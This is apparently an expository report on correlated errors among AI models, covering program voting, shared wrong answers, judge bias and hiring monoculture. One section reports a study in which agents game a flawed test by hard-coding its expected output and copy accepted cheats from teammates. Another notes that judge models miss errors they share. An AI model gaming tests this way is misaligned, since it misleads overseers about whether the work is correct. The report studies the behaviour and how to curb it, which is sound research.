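Of the 387 failures in an average program, about 157 were on the 419 shared inputs and 230 were on other inputs. Voting in groups of three eliminated nearly all of the 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131. A group fails on all 419 shared inputs whenever at least two of its members have the circle fault, which is why the worst groups still failed 419 times. This happens in 31% of groups, which is only slightly better than the 37.5% of single programs that have the fault.

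Larger voting groups would reduce these failures slowly. With five programs, about 27% of groups would fail on those inputs. That share would eventually fall to zero, because most of the 48 programs handle the circle correctly. If more than half of them had the fault, adding programs would increase the share, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

A shared fault does less damage to a fleet of AI agents that each handle different cases than to a panel that votes on the same case, because failures at a stable rate on unrelated inputs still average out. The 18 faulty programs would fail together if they all received the same difficult input at once, or if conditions changed and inputs that used to be rare became common everywhere. Then a developer who had spread the work across several models and programming languages would get less protection from that variety than they might expect.

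### Beyond one specification

Both experiments used the same missile-defence problem, and nearly all the joint failures in the 2026 version came from one mistake in geometry. A different problem might have produced no shared mistakes, or several. Ron and colleagues also generated only one program for each configuration, so they could not measure how much a single model's programs vary between attempts.

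Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks by having 12 language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. In about 66% of the pairs they compared, the two programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On tests at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input, this was true of 72% of pairs.

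The average reliability of a single program, meaning its chance of passing every test for a problem, was 0.88. Voting among three programs raised it to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. That was less than half of the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, all combinations | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
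| 3 | 43% | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 44% | 24% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly helped. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone, while the strongest pair of models reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

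The models in this study were mostly small or old by late 2026. Stronger models had less correlated failures with one another, so newer ones might do better. But contest problems are short and precise, so they leave less room for shared misreadings than most real software does.

Littlewood and Miller's model predicts the most benefit from pairing programs when their writers find different inputs hard, as people and AI models may. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this on three contest problems, using programs from 14 language models and thousands of human programs that predate such models. They studied pairs that fail only when both programs fail. On one problem, for programs that fail once in 10,000 cases on average, pairing two human programs reduced failures 168-fold, pairing two AI programs about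 3,300-fold, and pairing a human program with an AI one about 6,300-fold. If the programs failed independently, the reduction would be 10,000-fold.

Some of the mixed pairs were even more reliable than independence would predict, but Almeida and colleagues warn against taking the most extreme gains at face value. When a weak model fails often and haphazardly, its failures can overlap very little with those of a good human program, but the human program provides nearly all of the pair's reliability. The benefit also varied greatly between problems. On another problem, for programs that fail once in 100,000 cases, a mixed pair reduced failures only 407-fold, compared with 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. The human programs were also written without AI, and most software is no longer written that way.

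Developers cannot easily check whether two particular programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 cases, independence implies that they fail together once in ten billion. A million tests without a joint failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true joint failure rate is below about three in a million, which is 30,000 times the rate that independence implies.

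## Mistakes that language models share or copy

Using several language models instead of one may not make outcomes much more independent, even if competing companies train the models separately. The joint failures of the coding agents that repeated the missile-defence experiment suggest this, but nearly all of those failures came from one mistake in geometry. Other researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of models on thousands of questions.

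### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the one on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched.

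When two models both missed a question on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

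Having the same developer raised two models' agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face but only 2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture raised it by about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that included architecture. Accuracy mattered more than either. The statistical fit to the HELM data predicts 60% agreement on errors for two average models from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. One plausible reason is that better models make fewer haphazard mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

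Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that they call Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Using probabilities avoids treating a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split as opposite answers. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3). If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more often than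 unrelated models would and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues mainly studied models that grade other models. They tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Kim and colleagues observed similar inflation, which happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. A developer who uses one model to check another may therefore miss the errors they share, and a common cause could go unnoticed for longer.

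Newer studies have also found correlated answers across models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, which made the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

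Using models from different companies doesn't seem to reduce correlated errors much. In Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, the three pairs whose errors were most correlated each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven model families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as about 5.8 independent ones on the same task.

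The models are still far from interchangeable. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) compared 50 models on six prediction tasks and placed them somewhere between complete uniformity and wide variety. Even rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's predictions.

Shared training data could explain part of the overlap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by randomness in training from errors caused by the data. Retraining on the same data can remove the first kind, but it can't supply missing information. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, and the training data contain 1,000 random cases. There is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the group, and every model trained on those data may then fail on it. Five times as much data would cut that chance to below 1%. If five models instead had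 separate datasets of the original size, it would be equally unlikely that all five datasets missed the group. The theorem behind this example concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers in a worst case, but companies that train language models on much the same public text could face a similar problem.

### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

The chance baselines that Kim and Goel use treat all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. If that is false, even unrelated models will seem to have correlated errors, for the same reason that independently written programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and half of the questions are hard. Even if their errors are independent on every question, the models will both be wrong on 13% of questions, compared with the 9% that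 their overall accuracy of 70% would suggest. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of 0.19 between their errors.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this could matter. Algorithmic monoculture is when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that answers are otherwise independent. When they allowed only for ability, they found strong correlations between models. When they also allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

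This is a serious objection to reading the 60% figure as proof that models share flaws, but the difficulty estimates can themselves reflect shared flaws. Jo and colleagues estimated a separate difficulty for every answer option, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as hard to reject. If every model had picked up the same false belief from the same web pages, the method would count the question as difficult.

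The result also depends on which models are compared, because the method infers difficulty from their answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, those models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their training and architecture. The correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They found the same pattern in 57 simple classifiers that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they seemed unrelated until the researchers added other types of classifier. If all the models miss the same question, the data can't show whether the question is hard or the models share a blind spot.

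Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain any pattern of agreement. They therefore recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. They could not tell whether the models on HELM are independent. The models on Hugging Face fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their abilities, which the researchers take as evidence of some real monoculture.

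*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, the study used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, then measured how much more often the pair shared a wrong answer than this would predict. The excess averaged about 0.14 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum). The baseline doesn't allow for some questions being harder overall, so difficulty may account for part of this excess.

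They also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They compressed the models' responses to open-ended prompts separately and in pairs, because texts with similar patterns take up less space compressed together than separately. The pairs of models that differed most by this measure had an excess of 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the pairs that differed least. Choosing models this way might reduce shared errors, but even the most different pairs did not fail independently.

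For the aggregation argument, it matters less who is right about difficulty. When several agents face the same case, the covariance of their failures has two parts:

covariance of two failures = average covariance at a given difficulty + covariance due to differences in difficulty

Jo and colleagues dispute how large the first part is. But the variance of the total loss depends on the sum of the two parts, so both affect whoever bears the losses. In the example with easy and hard questions, the two models are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent models, even though only the questions connect them. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a more varied set of models can reduce errors due to shared training but not errors on questions that are hard for every model.

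In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separately measured the error that a model's answers to a question share and the error that varies between them. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, they found almost no correlation between the errors that remained in its answers. Across all the questions, the correlation between the errors of two answers from the same model was 0.91, because its answers to each question shared an error in the same direction. Thirty answers from one model therefore counted as only about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging them reduced the typical error by 1.7%, whereas averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by at least 74%.

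Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them would count as about 1.65 independent answers. Debate made the models agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error common to the whole team had hardly changed.

Having one model grade the same answer repeatedly also adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and the prompt.

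Errors that language models share could affect decisions that rely on their forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three models' forecasts equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, but excluding the 27% of questions where this seemed likely raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

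Spiro contrasts this with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters, and concludes that the three models behave like a single noisy oracle. That probably overstates how much the models have in common, because some of the correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so if two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, each is off by 0.7. Still, people who bet on these forecasts would have lost money on the same events, whichever of the three models they used.

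Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd forecasts on 179 open Metaculus questions moved towards what the models would later predict. Movement towards the true outcome explained this shift, and the models' forecasts had no significant additional effect. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

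### One model across many different questions

Measurements of agreement between models compare answers to the same question. A developer with a large fleet usually has one model handling many different cases, and needs to know whether its errors on those cases are correlated. Either correlation can be high when the other is low. If 100 hospitals run copies of one model on the same patient's records, the copies will mostly give the same answer and fail together. If each hospital uses its copy on a different patient, the errors may be unrelated. And if a faulty laboratory test has corrupted all 100 patients' records, using 100 different models may not help.

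A high rate of agreement between two models therefore doesn't measure how well one model's errors average out over different cases. That depends on whether an error on one case makes an error on the next more likely.

Benchmarks provide some evidence, because many contain groups of related questions. The usual standard error, which measures the uncertainty in a model's average score, assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to use a clustered standard error, which drops this assumption for questions in the same group. For every pair of questions in a group, the calculation multiplies the two scores' deviations from the model's average. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

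Miller gives both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the effective number of questions is the actual number divided by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | What the questions in a group share | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error divided by usual one | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
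| DROP | A passage of text | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

In DROP, a reading test, the 16 or so questions about a typical passage count as fewer than two independent questions. In MGSM, ten translations of one maths problem count as nearly three. In RACE-H, another reading test, clustering reduces the effective number of questions by only about a sixth. If all the groups in each benchmark were the same size, the correlation within a group would be about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

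Errors can cluster much more tightly when questions depend on a single rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment by applying formal rules, with about 45 questions for each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on the same rule ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. The 45 questions about a rule therefore provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent questions, and the benchmark's several thousand questions provide about as much as 130. A maintenance agent that misapplied one of these rules would probably make a similar mistake at every site where the rule came up.

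Clustering by broad subject is much weaker. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. For each pair, it took the difference between the two models' results on each question and measured how strongly these differences clustered by subject. The median correlation was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that cuts the effective number of questions to around 6,400. For one pair, the correlation was high enough to cut it to about 380. These figures probably understate how much a single model's errors cluster, because taking the difference cancels any difficulty that affects both models equally.

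A misread passage or rule mostly affects the cases that depend on it, like bad weather in one valley in the rescue example, so cases that involve different rules or topics are still almost independent. On this evidence, a fleet working on many unrelated topics could still average out much of its risk.

However, how the cases are spread across rules matters a great deal. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases, and results have a correlation of 0.9 between cases that depend on the same rule and are independent otherwise. If the cases are divided evenly among 100 rules, all 10,000 count as about 111 independent cases. If half of the cases depend on a single rule, all 10,000 count as about four.

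Benchmarks also provide little information about causes of error that affect every case. A single benchmark gives a model's overall error rate, but not how much that rate would change in a new setting. If the model's error rate is twice as high in deployment as in testing, it is higher on all topics at once, so spreading the work over more topics gives no protection. To estimate this risk, a developer would need to measure the same model repeatedly under different conditions.

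### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this for reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents ran on six leading commercial models, but about 80% used GPT-5.6 Luna.

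Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail that test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

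When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because accepted cheats are more likely to appear on problems where cheating is easy. But in other experiments, Vaid kept the problems the same and changed only the record. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. For GPT-4.1 the share went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's increased from 17% to 58%. Luna's starting rate was probably high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests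 would be accepted. In an earlier experiment, adding only that sentence raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

Such copying greatly reduces the effective number of agents. Suppose that one team in ten has an accepted cheat in its record, and that agents cheat at the rates Vaid observed, 94% with such a record and 4% without. The chance that any one agent cheats is 13%, and the correlation between teammates is about 0.64, so a team of 16 is equivalent to only about 1.5 independent agents. Cheating would still average out across separate teams, as long as they did not share a record. But copying also raises the average rate of cheating, from 4% to 13% in this example, so a developer who had tested agents only in isolation would misjudge both the expected outcome and its spread.

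Catching a cheat only partly stopped later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked best when they came early. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20% if the cheat had no label, but 82% of agents still cheated if the check had already accepted it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests.

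Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so agents don't always copy a cheat they can see.

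The choice of model mattered much more here than in the tests of knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for every setup. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The habit also carried over to new work, but mainly within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each task with a new agent may therefore keep one bad example from affecting many later choices, provided the new agent can't read a record that contains the example.

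## Hiring by one shared algorithm

An applicant who needs one job cares mostly about the chance of being turned down by every employer. An employer cares about how good its recruits are, and a government may care mainly about how many people find work. These outcomes all depend on the same hiring decisions, but correlation between those decisions affects each outcome differently.

Algorithmic monoculture is already common in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that many buy them from the same few vendors. In 2023, the vendor HireVue served more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies.

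### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from a single vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they share its errors, whereas the errors in their own rankings are independent. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

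Say there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. Suppose each such pair divides the ranking's probability by 2 when a firm does its own ranking and by 2.15 when the vendor does it. A firm then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor 59%.

| Rankings used | Average value of each firm's hire | Average total |
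|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 6.21 | 12.41 |
| One firm uses the vendor's | 6.36 for that firm, 6.15 for the other | 12.51 |
| Both firms use the vendor's | 6.17 | 12.33 |

Each firm gains by switching to the vendor, going from 6.21 to 6.36 if its rival has not switched and from 6.15 to 6.17 if it has. But once both have switched, each gets 6.17, less than the 6.21 it started with. The first switch raises the firms' total because the vendor's ranking is better, but the second lowers it because it removes an independent ranking.

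If the firms share a ranking, the firm that hires second must take the second name on the list. A firm with its own ranking can often still hire its first choice, and first choices are better on average than second choices. Separate rankings also give a strong candidate another chance if one firm ranks them too low. In the example, the best candidate ends up without a job 12.9% of the time when both firms use the vendor, compared with 11.6% when neither does.

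Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a loss is possible whenever the rankings meet two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate either ranking puts first is better on average than the one it puts second. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Then, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms would adopt, even though together they would do better with their own.

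The loss is often small, at under 1% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the total rises instead. In one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better with the same ranking as its rival than with an equally accurate independent one.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) proves a limit on the damage for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. If no candidate has a negative value, and each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, the best achievable total value is at most twice what the firms get by choosing freely.

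The proof compares the people hired under the best arrangement with those hired when firms choose freely. If at least half of the best total comes from people whom earlier firms also hire under free choice, the free-choice total includes that half. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who would still be available. The firms could get that much, on average, by switching one at a time to the rankings they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be getting at least that much.

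In the flawed rescue system, the shared cause made the total less certain without changing its expected value. In hiring, sharing an algorithm can lower the expected total, even if nothing unusual happens, because one firm's hire is no longer available to the other. So even a risk-neutral regulator would have a reason to care whether firms share an algorithm.

### The same person rejected by everyone

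Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. Someone who applies to all five will get 2.5 acceptances on average, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. But the chance that all five reject the same person is about 3% if they decide independently and 50% if they use the same algorithm with the same cutoff.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization and measure it as

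homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the separate failure rates

A value of 1 means that people are rejected by every employer only as often as they would be if the rejections were independent. The five employers with a shared algorithm score 16. If two employers each reject a share q of applicants and their rejections have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes 1 + ρ(1 − q)/q. When ρ is 0.1, homogenization is only 1.1 if each employer rejects half of its applicants, but 10.9 if each rejects one in 100. A small correlation matters more when failures are rare, as it did for the backup pumps.

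Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data makes outcomes more alike. They trained models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models learned either all from the same people's records or each from a separate random sample of the same size. Sharing records generally made outcomes more alike but barely changed the models' error rates, so an employer that checked only accuracy would miss the difference.

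The results for shared base models were mixed. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models built on CLIP, a large image model, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch did. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had all picked up the same quirks of a small dataset.

Philosophers disagree about whether being rejected everywhere is a wrong or just bad luck. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, begin with a single employer who chooses on arbitrary grounds, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. They define an arbitrary decision as one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. Such a decision is foolish, they argue, but it doesn't usually wrong the applicant, because employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of their race does wrong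 them, but not because it is arbitrary.)

Creel and Hellman think this changes when one algorithm makes decisions across a whole sector. Suppose the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to be poor employees. The algorithm might then reject every graduate of that college, and a well-qualified person could lose access to most jobs in the field. Excluding someone so broadly is a serious harm, and an arbitrary rule can't justify it. The algorithm could still pass standard tests of fairness between groups, because the people it misjudges may not share a race or sex.

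Creel and Hellman would therefore try to break up the pattern of exclusion instead of making each decision less arbitrary. They favour preventing one company's algorithms from dominating a sector, but warn that rival algorithms trained on the same data may still exclude the same people. They also propose adding some randomness to the decisions.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues is the first to follow real applicants across many employers that use the same vendor. It covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database.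 The models recommended 58% of applications on average, and employers typically rejected the rest.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. On this rough comparison, which ignores differences between positions, ten applications gave people about the same chance of at least one recommendation as 3.7 independent ones would have. The figure for ten applications is also less certain, because it comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation, while the figure for four comes from more than 35,000.

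The outcomes might be correlated because the vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that time. Twelve of the games were also the same for all positions. Different employers also shared 42 of the models, although few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Cohen and colleagues write that someone who seems to get several tries may be getting something closer to one.

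But Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Some people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for, in which case careful recruiters working separately might have rejected them too. Tests of language models have a similar problem, since several models can fail the same question because it is hard rather than because they share a flaw.

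The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. The researchers suggest that the extra correlation in their own data may be distinctive of centralised screening. But the comparison probably overstates the vendor's effect, because the earlier experiment used applicants designed to be about equally appealing. This removed most of the differences in quality that could lead separate recruiters to agree about real people.

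The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with models for jobs they had never applied for. Of the 939 people with usable results, none was rejected by all 495 models, and even the least successful was recommended by 52. But nobody applies for every job, and when the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

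Combining decisions across positions can also hide harm to particular groups. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Across all positions, no racial group fell below that threshold. But in about 11% of individual positions, the selection rate for Black applicants fell below it by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. A higher selection rate elsewhere doesn't help someone who applied for one of those jobs.

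### When the number of jobs is fixed

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 model, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) centers on the point that nobody can fill two full-time jobs at once. If several firms share a ranking and want the same person, all but one of them must move down the list. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, although monoculture changes which ten.

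Hedden and Raghavan show that separate algorithms don't necessarily make it harder to exclude someone, because an applicant can be shut out without every firm ranking them near the bottom. If every firm has a different first choice, an applicant they all rank second can get no job. With three applicants, two jobs and completely random rankings, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether the firms share an algorithm or use separate ones.

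Separate algorithms don't guarantee that people take turns missing out, either. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. Firm 1 ranks them A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C, and B misses out. If both rankings reverse the next year, B misses out again. If the firms had shared a single ranking, reversing it would have given a job to the applicant who missed out the first year.

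When the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people hired has no variance. If 100 equally promising applicants compete for 90 jobs, the correlation between any two applicants' outcomes is −1/99, because one person's success slightly lowers everyone else's chances. The two rescue centres competing for one helicopter are the smallest example of this.

The defence depends on looking at jobs rather than screening results. A pymetrics model recommends everyone above a cutoff, so the number of recommendations isn't fixed, and sharing a model can increase the number of people who get no recommendations. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screening stage is usually worth little unless it leads to a job. The hiring data fit their view fairly well. The average position had about 2,400 applications, and the algorithm recommended more than half of them, so it probably didn't leave many jobs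 unfilled. The data can't confirm this because they don't include final hiring decisions.

The number of people hired could still fall if firms pursue the same candidates, because they waste interviews on people whom other firms are also interviewing. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) study this congestion in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* and find that firms can do much better by allowing for their rivals' behaviour than by simply following the algorithm's recommendations.

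Creel and Hellman object to excluding a particular person everywhere for no good reason, and none of this fully answers that objection. It does show that separate algorithms are not an obvious remedy, since they also leave some qualified people without work.

### One algorithm made from many

Hedden and Raghavan take the informational objection more seriously. Its strongest version comes from a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which each firm scores every candidate at their true value plus an independent error. Candidates who score high enough at any one firm get an offer. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%, as long as very large errors are rare enough. If large errors are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes no better than random. A single shared algorithm makes the same errors however many firms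 use it.

Even in this model, monoculture benefits successful applicants, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favourite.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm could be an ensemble, which combines the scores of many separate algorithms. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose values had a standard deviation of 1, with errors of 0.5 in each firm's estimates. Averaging all the firms' estimates into one shared score produced the best hires. Separate estimates came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. The ensemble uses all the firms' information in each decision, rather than only one firm's as with separate estimates.

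The simulation assumes that the firms' errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible. Averaging ten independent estimates would reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.16, but only to 0.37 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Correlation therefore weakens both the ensemble and the variety among firms that the ensemble is meant to replace.

An ensemble may also be impractical. Someone would have to collect the data and build all the separate algorithms, or ask every hiring manager for an opinion, which could defeat the purpose of automating the work. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm can gain by finding good candidates the shared algorithm overlooks.

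Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may lead to too little exploration. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate's profile, a platform may stop showing it and never discover the mistake. Separate systems are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for people who repeatedly choose between two options and always pick whichever looks best so far. Given enough time, separate groups that don't share information are collectively more likely to identify the better option.

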